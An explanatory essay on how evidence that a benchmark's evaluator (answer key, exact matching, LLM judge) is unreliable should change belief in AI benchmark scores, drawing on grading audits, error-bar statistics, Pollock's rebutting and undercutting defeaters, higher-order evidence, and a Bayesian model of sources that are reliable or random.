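# Whether evidence that an evaluator is unreliable should discount benchmark scores

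## What a benchmark score claims, and where evaluators go wrong

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks on which researchers and companies test a model. The score is usually the percentage of answers that count as correct. Developers publish it in release announcements, and outsiders use it to compare models and to judge how fast the field is moving. A human rater, a short program that compares text, a set of software tests, or a second AI model marks each answer. Most of these markers rely on an answer key, which is a list of reference answers. The marker and the key together make up the evaluator.

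Evidence of an evaluator's mistakes may turn up long after a score has begun to circulate. Some of these mistakes call for raising the score, although the natural reaction is to discount it. Discounting can also mean several different operations.

### One answer, from question to claim

PHYBench is a set of physics problems that runs up to Olympiad difficulty. In one problem, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, tied together by a rope at the height of their centres, and a fourth ball of the same weight P sits on top. The task is to find the tension in the rope, and the answer key gives (√6/18)P. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) put the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which answered P/(3√6). The two expressions are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the second by √6 shows, but PHYBench's evaluator, a rule-based program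 for comparing formulas, gave the model's answer a score of zero.

A zero like that lowers a model's average score. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 26.5% under the original evaluator on 100 PHYBench problems, with four attempts at each. People had concluded from averages like this one that leading models still struggle with advanced physics. After experts dealt with the faulty marking and the faulty problems, the model averaged 90% on the 87 problems they kept.

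*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from articles dated 2018 to 2024, describes the same chain in general terms. Benchmark developers start with a phenomenon, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning, and choose a task to stand in for it, such as grade-school word problems. They score the answers with a metric, then make a claim about the phenomenon. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, 17.1% used a large language model to mark answers (an "LLM judge"), and 13.0% used human ratings. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) later called the LLM judge the dominant way of evaluating language models.

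### The basic terms, on 141 answers

Exact matching passes an answer only if its text matches a reference answer. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) checked this rule against human judgment in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. Two language models answered open-ended factual questions, two annotators labelled the answers, and a third settled disagreements. That left 141 answers with a clear verdict, 115 correct and 26 wrong. If the human labels are right, exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones.

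| Term | Meaning | Exact matching on the 141 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | Share of answers that the evaluator marked correct | 67 of 141, or 48% |
| True score | Share that an error-free evaluator would have marked correct on the same kind of question | 115 of 141, or 82% |
| Sensitivity | Chance that the evaluator accepts a correct answer | 67 of 115, or 58% |
| Specificity | Chance that the evaluator rejects a wrong answer | 26 of 26, or 100% |
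| Reliability | How well the marks track the truth | Poor: about one mark in three is wrong |
| Consistency | Giving the same answer the same mark twice | Perfect: the program never varies |

Youden's J, a common summary of reliability, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It equals 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose marks carry no information. Exact matching gets 0.58 here.

Two of these terms, "reliability" and "true score", have different meanings in educational and psychological testing. "Reliability" there means roughly what the table calls consistency. *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing (2014 Edition)*, which the American Educational Research Association publishes with two other US bodies, treats a wrong answer key as a systematic error, which reduces a test's validity but not its reliability. A "true score" is the average score a person would get over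 endless repetitions of the test, so it includes the effect of any wrong key.

Applying classical reliability statistics to LLM judges can badly mislead evaluators. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. A classical reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. The coefficient depended mostly on how Zhu had built the set of answers, so it showed almost nothing about the judge's reliability.

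### Three kinds of fault

A zero is deserved when the question and key are correct and the model's answer is wrong, which Ansari and colleagues call a model error. In a grader error, the question, key and answer are all correct, but the evaluator rejects the answer, as happened with the rope. In a benchmark error, the question or the key is defective. The key may be wrong, the conditions may contradict each other, or the problem may omit an assumption it needs to have a single answer.

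Their "grader error" covers only correct answers that were rejected, but an evaluator can also accept wrong ones. On four of their six benchmarks, the auditors looked only at questions where the evaluator had failed every one of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts, so they could not have found wrong answers it had accepted. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, which is the opposite pattern to exact matching. Changing how strict an evaluator is can also reduce one error while increasing the other. When Feng and colleagues passed any answer that contained a reference answer, false rejections fell from 48 to 19, but two of the 26 wrong answers were accepted.

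*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous questions, which have several reasonable readings but only one accepted answer, from incorrect answer keys and from grading problems, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". Such defects tend to last because, as Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, benchmark labels are frozen at release and builders of later benchmarks copy them with their errors.

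A wrong answer key affects the interpretation of a score much as a marking error does, because the answer deserved one mark and got another. An ambiguous question is worse, because there may be no fact about how an error-free evaluator would have marked the answer. Such a question doesn't belong in a true score unless someone repairs it.

The error rates alone don't distinguish between these faults. Exact matching's sensitivity of 58% reflects all of them. Some of the correct answers it rejected were paraphrases that a better program would have recognised. Others were rejected because the reference was partly wrong or the list of acceptable answers was incomplete.

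### Systematic and random error

An LLM judge may mark the same answer differently on two runs. Feng and colleagues split the judge's error into a systematic part, the average error over many runs, and a fluctuation around that average. Averaging independent runs shrinks the fluctuation but not the systematic part.

This is why consistency is weak evidence of reliability. Norman and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges, and two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored above 0.95 for agreement with their own repeated judgments but favoured one position when comparing two answers. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between the first position's share of wins and one half. The bias was 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini, against 0.002 for the least biased judge.

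A steady judge may also just be unresponsive. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) require a judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality of an answer intact, and to change it when a minimal edit alters that quality. Judges that did well on the first requirement, scoring 0.945, scored only 0.319 on the second.

Purely random marking errors generally don't cancel out when answers are marked right or wrong. Suppose a judge flips one mark in ten at random, and a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. Because there are more correct answers than wrong ones, the judge fails 90 correct answers and passes only 10 wrong ones, so the observed score is 82% instead of 90%. In the terms of Feng and colleagues, the flips leave an average error of a tenth on every answer, and that average error is systematic.

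### What ordinary error bars leave out

Some published scores carry a margin of error, and a reader might think it already allows for all this. It usually measures sampling error, the luck of the draw in which questions the benchmark happens to contain. The formulas for it are ordinary statistics, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic, set out how to apply them to language-model evaluations. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and writes the mark on question i as

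sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

where xᵢ is the average mark the model would get on that question and εᵢ is the variation from one attempt to the next. For right-or-wrong marks with average s on n independent questions, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. A score of 70% on 1,000 questions therefore has a standard error of about 1.4 points and an interval from 67.2% to 72.8%. The interval widens when questions come in related groups. On DROP, where many questions share a reading passage, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error.

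These formulas take the marks as given. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, object that such error bars assume the evaluator's labels are true. The objection matters most for systematic error. The error bar includes a judge's run-to-run fluctuation, which is part of εᵢ, but a systematic error shifts xᵢ, so adding questions only narrows the interval around the wrong number. With a million questions like those of Feng and colleagues, exact matching would still give a score of about 48%, with almost no margin of error. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

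### How the test was run

Two scores for the same model on the same benchmark can also differ because the testers ran it differently. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, gives examples from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Changing the scaffold, the software that supplies the model with tools and instructions, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Scores can also depend on which company hosts the model. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some hosts and less than 40% through others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Some hosts returned errors or cut-off responses, and Epoch AI deliberately counted persistent errors as failures in this experiment.

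Not every spread of this kind is a real effect. Epoch AI also varied the prompt and sampling settings for another model on GPQA-Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%. The Decoder cited the range as an example of how configuration changes results, but left out Epoch AI's remark that the differences were not statistically significant. The test has only 198 questions, so by the standard-error formula above, a single run at 77% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

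A model's score can differ between setups without any marking error. A better scaffold may help the model produce more working repairs, and the software tests may correctly judge the repairs made with each scaffold. An accurate score therefore describes a model together with its setup. The distinction between setup effects and marking errors is not always clear, since an evaluator that records a zero for a failed connection is marking an answer the model never gave.

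### Right marks and the wrong claim

Even if every answer is marked correctly, the average score may not support the claim drawn from it. This is the question of validity. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon the benchmark is supposed to measure. That phenomenon is typically something like "mathematical reasoning". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that nobody can measure this directly, as one can measure height. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses a school mathematics exam designed for pupils without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so even a flawlessly marked score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

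An evaluator can also measure the wrong thing accurately. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an LLM judge that was meant to catch false assertions by AI agents working in a team. The judge counted every incompatible statement, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges reproduced the failure when the researchers scored their labels in the original way. Better labeling did not fix the problem, because the error was in what the count included.

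### What "discount" can mean

In a hypothetical example, an LLM judge gives a model an observed score of 70%. Checks on the judge have shown that it accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. Lee and colleagues use the same rates in their own illustration. Youden's J is 0.6, almost the same as for exact matching on the 141 answers, but this judge errs mostly by accepting wrong answers, whereas exact matching erred only by rejecting correct ones.

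Someone who wants to discount the 70% could mean any of the following:

- Change the number, down or up. This takes some knowledge of the direction and size of the errors. When both error rates are available, a simple formula does it.
- Keep 70% as the best guess but widen the interval around it, because the usual margin covers only the choice of questions.
- Move the estimate towards what one expected beforehand. If the model's results elsewhere had suggested 55%, the new estimate lands somewhere between 55% and 70%.
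- Leave the number alone and give it less weight next to other benchmarks, in an index or in a decision about which model to use.
- Discard it. One can throw out the whole score or only the bad questions, as Ansari and colleagues did with 13 of their 100 PHYBench problems.

The choice of operation matters because a score may need to be raised and also given a wider interval, and a reader who simply lowers it because the evaluator was poor makes it less accurate. In the 70% example, the judge passes three in ten wrong answers, which inflates the score, and fails one in ten correct answers, which deflates it. Lee and colleagues show that raw scores from such a judge are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. Even when both error rates are known, one has to calculate the true score to tell whether it is above or below 70%.

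## Evidence against the evaluator and evidence against the score

In the 70% example, knowing only that the judge makes errors was not enough to tell whether the score was too high or too low. John Pollock, an American philosopher who worked on this kind of problem from the late 1960s, distinguished evidence against a conclusion from evidence against the step that leads to it. For a benchmark, the first would be evidence that the true score is not 70%, and the second would be evidence that the judge's 70% is a poor guide to the true score.

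### Pollock's two kinds of defeater

*Defeasible Reasoning*, by Pollock, starts from reasoning that supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, may reasonably conclude that all swans are white. If they then see a black swan in Australia, they must give up the conclusion, even though every earlier observation is still correct. Pollock calls such reasoning defeasible and the new information a defeater.

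The black swan is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. A rebutting defeater need not be decisive. If Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, he could be mistaken, but his report still counts against the conclusion.

*Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) illustrates the other kind, undercutting defeaters, with an object that looks red. Normally, its looking red is a reason to believe it is red. Then the observer learns that red lights are shining on it, and that such lights can make things look red when they are not. The observer loses that reason but gains no reason to believe the object is some other colour, since, as Pollock writes, "red objects look red in red light too."

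His definition is more exact. When a person infers Q from P, they rely on the thought that P wouldn't be true unless Q were true. An undercutting defeater is any reason to believe this thought is false or, in his shorthand, that P does not guarantee Q. A rebutting defeater is any reason to deny Q itself. For the benchmark, P is "the judge passed 70% of the answers" and Q is "about 70% of the answers are correct".

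### A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers

Suppose a check on the judge shows only that it accepts 30% of wrong answers. This fits the definition of an undercutter, because the judge could have passed 70% of the answers even if the share that were correct was quite different. The size of the difference depends on how many of the correct answers the judge accepts, which is unknown.

| Share of correct answers that the judge accepts | True score behind an observed 70% |
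|---|---|
| 100% | 57% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 87% | about 70% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 100% |

For instance, if 80 of every 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts 80% of correct answers passes 64 of them. If it also passes 6 of the 20 wrong answers, it passes 70 answers in total.

If the judge accepts fewer than about 87% of correct answers, the true score is above the reported 70%. So the finding justifies a wider interval around the score, but not a specific lower score. Sampling error aside, the true score can't be below 57%, so the result still supports the claim that the model gets more than half the answers right.

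Undercutting is complete when the marks carry no information. A judge that accepts 70% of wrong answers and 70% of correct ones would give roughly 70% to any model. A reader who learns this should go back to what they expected before seeing the score. If similar models' results had suggested about 60%, their estimate should return to about 60%, with the same uncertainty as before. The reader has no new reason to think the model is poor. Pollock makes the same point about Herbert, who might be incompetent and still have been right by accident.

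Pollock at first held that a defeater either defeats an argument outright or leaves it untouched. By 2001 he had changed his mind, because of lotteries with unequal chances. If one ticket is far less likely to win than any other, it seems reasonable to conclude that it will lose, but that conclusion seems much weaker if the ticket is only very slightly less likely to win. He therefore assigns numerical strengths and subtracts the defeater's strength from the argument's, with a minimum of zero. A defeater of strength 3 reduces an argument of strength 5 to 2, and a defeater of strength 8 reduces it to 0. In the second case, the leftover 3 supports the opposite conclusion if the defeater is a rebutter, but an undercutter has no opposite conclusion to support.

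Pollock's subtraction rule assumes that adding the same amount to both strengths changes nothing, and he doesn't say how to measure the strength of a benchmark score. He also denies that his strengths behave like probabilities. His rule correctly treats partial undercutting as a reduction in strength, but unlike probability models of reliability, it can't supply an estimate.

### Experts who find 55%

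Now suppose that nobody has measured the judge's error rates, but experts have re-marked this model's answers and found 55% correct. This result is a rebutter, because it is a reason to believe that the true score isn't 70%, and it provides 55% as an alternative estimate.

How far to adjust the score depends partly on how many answers the experts marked. The standard-error formula for independent questions gives 55% on 400 answers a 95% interval of 50% to 60%. With 40 answers, the interval is about 40% to 70%, so the re-marking is very weak evidence against the original score.

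Pollock notes that rebutting works in both directions, so the judge's 70% counts against the experts' 55% as much as the 55% counts against the 70%. In his example, Jones walks into a windowless room and says it is raining, then Smith walks in and says it isn't. A listener who trusts them equally should form no belief about whether it is raining. Similarly, the experts' figure should be preferred only if there is reason to trust their marks more than the judge's. If the experts relied on the same faulty answer key as the judge, their marks would be no more trustworthy on the questions where the key is wrong.

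The re-marking is also evidence about the judge. If the experts are right, the judge passed 15 more answers in every hundred than it should have, so at least 15 of every hundred marks were wrong, and the judge accepted at least a third of the 45 wrong answers. McGrath (2021) points out in *Undercutting Defeat* that one defeater can both rebut and undercut. The experts' finding does both, but to different scores. It rebuts this model's score and undercuts the scores that the judge gave to other models. It doesn't show what those other scores should have been, since the judge may be more lenient with some models than others.

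### What undercutting leaves standing

On Pollock's account, a conclusion stands as long as at least one argument for it is undefeated. If human raters had also passed 70% of the answers, their result would still support the score even if the LLM judge turned out to be worthless. But the arguments have to be independent. Two judges that use the same answer key are both unreliable if the key is wrong, and so are two benchmarks if one copied wrong labels from the other.

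Agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it may appear. Pollock imagines that Brown and Smith both report that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated. He argues that the weight of their agreement depends on how often a report is true when two different people make it, and that this varies with the people. If speakers report independently, their agreement supports the report. But Pollock also describes a community whose members tend to confirm each other's statements only when they are making things up, and there agreement would be evidence against the report. Where a pair of LLM judges falls between these extremes is an empirical question.

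An undercutter can itself be attacked. In the story of the swans, a reliable man named Simon says that Herbert is incompetent. This discredits Herbert's report, so the argument from the white swans counts again. An audit of a judge can be discredited in the same way. The annotators behind the 30% finding may have used a faulty key, and many of the "wrong" answers that the judge accepted may have been correct. If so, the score regains the standing it had before the audit, but no more, because a failed attack on the judge is not evidence that the judge is good.

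If Jones says that Smith is untrustworthy and Smith says the same of Jones, then on Pollock's analysis a listener should accept neither accusation. Similarly, if two LLM judges each reject the other's verdicts, a reader should accept neither rejection until someone checks both judges against labels from another source.

### Findings that undercut and rebut

Many findings about evaluators meet both of Pollock's definitions. Suppose the judge's passes give a score of 70%, and experts then find that one in five of those passes was a wrong answer and that none of the fails was a mistake. This finding undercuts the score because a pass no longer guarantees a correct answer. It also rebuts the score because it implies that the true score is 56%, four-fifths of 70%. An audit that records the direction of the errors as well as their number will usually both undercut and rebut the score.

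A known one-sided bias has a similar effect even when nobody has measured its size. On the 141 answers that Feng and colleagues checked, exact matching accepted no wrong answers. If it never does, its 48% is a floor. The claim that the models answered exactly 48% correctly is then in trouble, while the claim that they answered at least 48% correctly is as well supported as ever. (None out of 26 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, so the floor is somewhat soft.)

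The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* reports an argument by the philosopher Joshua DiPaolo that learning a wall is lit by a red light undercuts the belief that the wall is red but has no effect on the belief that it is not. A wall that doesn't look red even under a red light probably isn't red. A one-sided evaluator's passes and fails differ in the same way. Zhu's judge almost never rejected a checklist point that was present, so its rejections remain good evidence, while its acceptances need checking. With exact matching, the acceptances are the reliable verdicts.

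Pollock also counts a finding as undercutting when it replaces one estimate with another. People often infer "this F is G" from "most Fs are G". Learning that this F is also an H, and that a different proportion of the Fs that are H are G, undercuts the inference. Suppose a judge's marks are right on 95% of answers in general but on only 70% of long answers. For a model that writes long answers, the 70% figure replaces the 95%, so the reader still has a usable error rate.

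In practice, whether a finding gives the direction and size of the errors matters more than which label it gets.

### Whether undercutting can be defined

Some philosophers doubt that undercutting is a coherent notion. In *On the Very Idea of Undercutting Defeat*, Demircioglu (2021) starts from the premise that any defeat requires a person to have evidence E that supports a claim, and further evidence E′ such that E and E′ together do not support it. In rebuttal, E′ supports the opposite claim. In undercutting, as usually described, E′ destroys the support that E gave. But then E no longer supports the claim, so the case fails the first requirement.

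Demircioglu gives two arguments against an obvious repair, on which E supports the claim at first and E′ later destroys that support. The first is that someone may learn both things at once, for example if a friend mentions the red lighting just as the red-looking books come into view, and this should count as undercutting if anything does. The second is that whether E supports a claim can't depend on who has which evidence, since acquiring E′ changes the person but not E.

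Another repair is to treat E′ only as evidence that E fails to support the claim in this case. Demircioglu answers that if E does support the claim in this case, then E′ is misleading and E still supports the claim, just as a runner who has won a race has still won it if somebody says otherwise. He rejects several further variants and concludes that no adequate notion is available.

Pollock's point about proportions suggests an answer. "This judge is right on 95% of answers" and "this judge is right on 70% of long answers" can both be true, regardless of who knows them. If a reader knows only the general figure, a pass on a long answer strongly supports the claim that the answer is correct. If the reader knows both figures, the pass supports that claim less. The general figure is still true, but the reader now knows that the figure for long answers applies. That figure isn't itself a reason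 to think a particular answer is wrong, so it isn't a rebuttal. This account seems to be enough for evaluators, because the support a mark gives depends on how often such marks are right. It may not cover every case that interests philosophers, since deductive reasoning, for instance, has no obvious counterpart to the two proportions.

### Whether one must know what a belief rests on

Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, accepts that undercutting happens but thinks Pollock misdescribed it. They agree that it happens when a pollster finds that 87% of 1,000 Texans say they will vote Republican, then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping coins. But they disagree about a milk taster. In McGrath's tidied version of the case, the taster believes she judges milk by taste, when she really goes by smell alone. Someone tells her, wrongly, that she is hallucinating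 smells. This gives her a reason to think her experience of smell guarantees nothing about the milk, which is all Pollock's definition requires. Yet she still seems entitled to believe the milk is fine, since as far as she knows her opinion has nothing to do with smell.

Sturgeon concludes that an undercutter weakens a belief only in combination with a further belief about where that belief came from. He supports this with an unpublished thought experiment by the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. A burglar intends to look at a house and to break in only if he sees no alarm. Before he looks, his expectation of breaking in depends on whether there is an alarm. Once he has looked, the alarm cannot affect his decision any further, because it affected it only through what he saw. To update correctly, he has to recognize that his new opinion about the alarm came from looking.

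Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects each of Sturgeon's charges, including the charge that rebutters and undercutters work in fundamentally different ways. McGrath sides with Pollock about beliefs inferred from other beliefs, such as the pollster's. The coin flips make the pollster's inference inappropriate whether or not he has any view about the source of his opinion. McGrath sides with Sturgeon about beliefs that come straight from experience, such as the taster's. Evidence against the source undermines these beliefs only through a belief about that source. McGrath calls this higher-order defeat and treats it as a separate kind. *Dualism about undercutting defeat* (2024) likewise argues that whether Pollock or Sturgeon is right depends on what the defeater targets.

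A conclusion drawn from a benchmark score is an inference, so on McGrath's account evidence against the evaluator is enough to undercut it. The disagreement with Sturgeon still matters in practice, for example when someone forms an opinion of a model from a leaderboard but misremembers it as coming from their own use. If the leaderboard's judge turns out to be worthless, the opinion is not undercut on Sturgeon's account, because the person doesn't connect it with the judge. McGrath holds that people are responsible for the actual basis of their beliefs, even if they have good reason to think a belief rests on something else. McGrath's standard is more useful for published claims, and a record of which evaluator produced each score makes it possible to apply.

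An audit may count against a benchmark score even for someone who has not read it. *The No Defeater Clause* (Graf, 2025) describes "normative defeaters", which are evidence that a person lacks but ought to have. An unopened letter on one's own desk may count, but a letter still at the post office does not. A published audit of a benchmark seems much like the letter on the desk for a company that advertises its score on that benchmark.

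Graf also reports a disagreement over whether a groundless doubt can defeat a belief. On the traditional view, a defeater needs some support of its own, while others hold that merely believing one's source is bad is enough. Sturgeon leans toward the second view. In his example, a woman presupposes for no reason that her eyes mislead her, and so she shouldn't trust them. Even if he is right, her presupposition gives nobody else a reason to distrust their own eyes. Similarly, a reader with an unfounded suspicion of LLM judges may be inconsistent in relying on a judge's score, but the suspicion is no argument against the score.

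### Doubting oneself and doubting an instrument

Evidence of unreliability can also concern the person doing the reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Aisha, a pilot who correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then realizes that at her altitude a lack of oxygen may be impairing her thinking without her feeling it. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at that height get the right answer only half the time. Philosophers call such evidence higher-order evidence, and they disagree about whether it should make her less confident about the fuel.

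Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, holds that evidence of our own unreliability must affect what we believe. In one of his cases, a volunteer solves a simple logic puzzle and is very confident in his answer, then hears that his coffee contained a drug. The drug makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, though they feel normal. Christensen argues that the volunteer should become less confident, and that even a flawless reasoner should after hearing the same news. He grants that this evidence is peculiar. It affects what the volunteer should believe about the puzzle, but not what a friend with the same information should believe. It can also require people to withhold belief in a conclusion that does follow from what they know.

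In *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, White (2009) asks whether people should regard their own faculties and other people's as an outsider would regard two thermometers. If so, it seems that people may not trust their own convictions over someone else's unless they have a prior reason to think they are more likely to be right. White suggests, on probabilistic grounds, that this predicament may not be as bad as it seems.

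Lasonen-Aarnio makes the main opposing case in *Higher‐Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a version in which Aisha's gauges and maps logically entail that she has enough fuel. News about her altitude does not remove the entailment. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, she must believe that she has enough fuel, and telling her to suspend judgment implies that rationality requires her to break one of its own requirements. One might add exceptions to the rules, but people can receive misleading evidence about rules with exceptions too. One might rank the rules, but then the ranking either goes on forever or stops at a rule that no evidence can defeat. Lasonen-Aarnio asks why, if some rule is immune to defeat, it could not be the original one.

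A further objection is that the principle can undermine itself. Someone who believes that higher-order evidence defeats beliefs may get higher-order evidence against that belief, for example when equally able philosophers reject it. Some defenders exempt the principle from its own scope. Christensen replies that the principle may be correct even when people have good reason to doubt it.

Those who deny that higher-order evidence should affect Aisha's belief about the fuel still have to say what she should think of her own reasoning. On one view, she should believe that she has enough fuel and also that her evidence probably doesn't support this. On another, she should dismiss the worry about her reasoning. Sophie Horowitz objects that, on the first view, Aisha could keep her conclusions through many such flights, count each conclusion as correct, and infer from this record that altitude never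 affected her.

Most of the arguments against lowering confidence don't apply to a grader. An observed score of 70% doesn't entail a true score of 70%, so a reader can doubt it without breaking a rule of logic. The peculiarity that Christensen noticed also disappears, because a judge's error rate bears equally on what every reader should believe. Comparing a judge with a thermometer raises no puzzle, because everyone except the judge already views it from the outside. Aisha has to put aside gauge readings that she can still see, whereas the reader of a published score usually has only the number. Readers who do have the answers can use them, so someone who checks the algebra in the rope problem can ignore the zero from PHYBench's program.

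Horowitz's objection does apply to LLM judges. If a judge's marks are certified by the judge itself, or by a second copy of the same model, the judge builds up a flawless record just as Aisha would. The self-undermining problem has a counterpart too. If an LLM audits LLM judges and finds that LLMs can't mark such answers reliably, that finding casts doubt on the audit. An auditor can avoid this problem by using labels from a different source, but someone who doubts her own reasoning mid-flight doesn't have that option.

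The philosophical dispute still applies in full to the people who do the marking. In one of Christensen's examples, a hospital doctor makes a diagnosis, learns that she has been awake for 36 hours, and lowers her confidence until she can recheck her thinking. An expert who re-marks benchmark answers after a night without sleep faces the same question of whether to trust her own verdicts less. The people who read her marks can treat her lack of sleep like any other fact about an instrument, and look up or measure how often tired experts mark such answers incorrectly.

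## How far belief should move when trust in the evaluator is uncertain

Often nobody has measured how many mistakes an evaluator makes. A company may announce that its new model met some standard, according to a judge that outsiders have never tested. Readers start with a rough idea of how likely the model was to meet the standard and how far to trust the judge, and the verdict should change both estimates.

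### A source that is either reliable or random

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Bayesian epistemology*, apply the same simple model to witnesses and scientific instruments. In this model, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and reports at random. The person who receives the report doesn't know which kind it is.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of meeting the standard, the evaluator has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable evaluator passes half of all models at random. In 1,000 such cases, the evaluator is reliable in 500 and passes exactly the 150 models that meet the standard. In the other 500, it passes 250 models, of which 75 (30%) meet the standard. In total, 225 of the 400 models that pass meet the standard, so a pass raises the probability that a model meets it from 30% to about 56%.

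With h for the prior probability that the model meets the standard, t for the probability that the evaluator is reliable, and a for the share that an unreliable evaluator passes, the formula is

P(meets the standard | pass) = h(t + (1 − t)a) / (ht + (1 − t)a)

| Chance that the evaluator is reliable | Model meets the standard, after a pass | Model meets the standard, after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
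| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A pass never takes the probability below 30%, however little the reader trusts the evaluator. Of the 400 passes, 150 came from a reliable evaluator, and all of them were deserved. The other 250 came from a random evaluator, and 30% of them were deserved, the same share as without a test. The probability after a pass is a weighted average of 100% and 30%, so it can't be lower than 30%. It could fall further only if the evaluator passed bad models more often than good ones, for example because its comparison was coded backwards, and the calculation assumes this doesn't happen.

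Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe a test harness they built for comparing AI agents. A mismatch between two programming languages made it record every script failure as a success. An evaluator with that fault is a random evaluator that passes everything, so a is 1. A reader who gives even odds to such a fault should raise their belief from 0.3 to only 0.46 after a pass. A fail would be conclusive, since the faulty evaluator never issues one.

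For a single verdict, being unsure whether the evaluator is perfect or random has the same effect as knowing that it makes mistakes at a certain rate. If the evaluator has a 50% chance of being perfect (t = 0.5) and a random evaluator passes half of all models (a = 0.5), a model that meets the standard has a 75% chance of passing and one that doesn't has a 25% chance. The difference between these two rates, Youden's J, is 0.5, and in this model it always equals t.

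### What an unexpected pass does to trust

The verdict should also change how much the reader trusts the evaluator. In the same 1,000 cases, a reliable evaluator passes 30% of models and a random one passes 50%, which makes a pass slight evidence that the evaluator is random. Only 150 of the 400 passes came from a reliable evaluator, so a pass lowers the chance that the evaluator is reliable from 0.5 to 0.375. A fail raises that chance to 0.58.

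Belief after the pass should be 0.56. This is the average of 1, the belief if the pass is conclusive, and 0.3, the belief if it is uninformative, with the updated trust of 0.375 as the weight on 1. A reader who began with even odds on reliability can easily forget to update them and weight the two values equally, which gives 0.65.

A surprising pass can raise or lower trust in the evaluator. If an unreliable evaluator would pass only 20% of everything it grades, the same unexpected pass raises the chance that the evaluator is reliable from 0.5 to 0.6, and the model's chance of meeting the standard rises to 0.72. Trust falls after a pass only if a bad evaluator was more likely than a good one to give it, or h < a. So a person who takes a surprising score as a sign of a bad evaluator needs to explain what a bad evaluator would have done. This is easy for a judge that gives long answers higher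 scores and a model that writes them. But a strict program like exact matching hardly ever passes a wrong answer, so an unexpectedly high score is weak evidence that the program is at fault.

### When suspicion becomes an excuse

Someone who dislikes a result can misuse this reasoning to ignore it. They can argue that the evaluator passed an obviously bad model, so the evaluator is bad and the pass doesn't count. In the probability model used here, the pass does lower trust in the evaluator, but only to 0.375, and the reader's belief that the evaluated model is good must still rise from 0.3 to 0.56.

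Belief returns to 0.3 only if the reader counts the pass more than once. If the reader takes the lowered trust of 0.375 and evaluates the same pass again from the start, the result is 0.49 instead of 0.56. A third round gives 0.42 and a fourth gives 0.38. These answers would be correct if the evaluator had instead passed several separate models, each with an independent 30% chance of meeting the standard.

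| Separate unpromising models passed | Chance that the evaluator is reliable | Chance that any one of them meets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.38 |

If an evaluator passes four out of four unpromising models, we should be suspicious of it, and its later passes should lower our confidence in the earlier ones. But if it has passed only one, objecting to that pass four times doesn't justify more suspicion than the pass itself does.

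The prior also has to rest on evidence other than the score in question. A 30% estimate based on other benchmarks or on the record of similar models can count against the evaluator. If the estimate only reflects a wish that the model should fail, the calculation turns that wish into distrust of the evaluator. Swapping the outcomes is a practical check. With a prior of 0.7, an unexpected fail lowers trust from 0.5 to 0.375, exactly as an unexpected pass does with a prior of 0.3. A developer who audits the grader after every disappointing score but never after a flattering one is therefore not applying the model.

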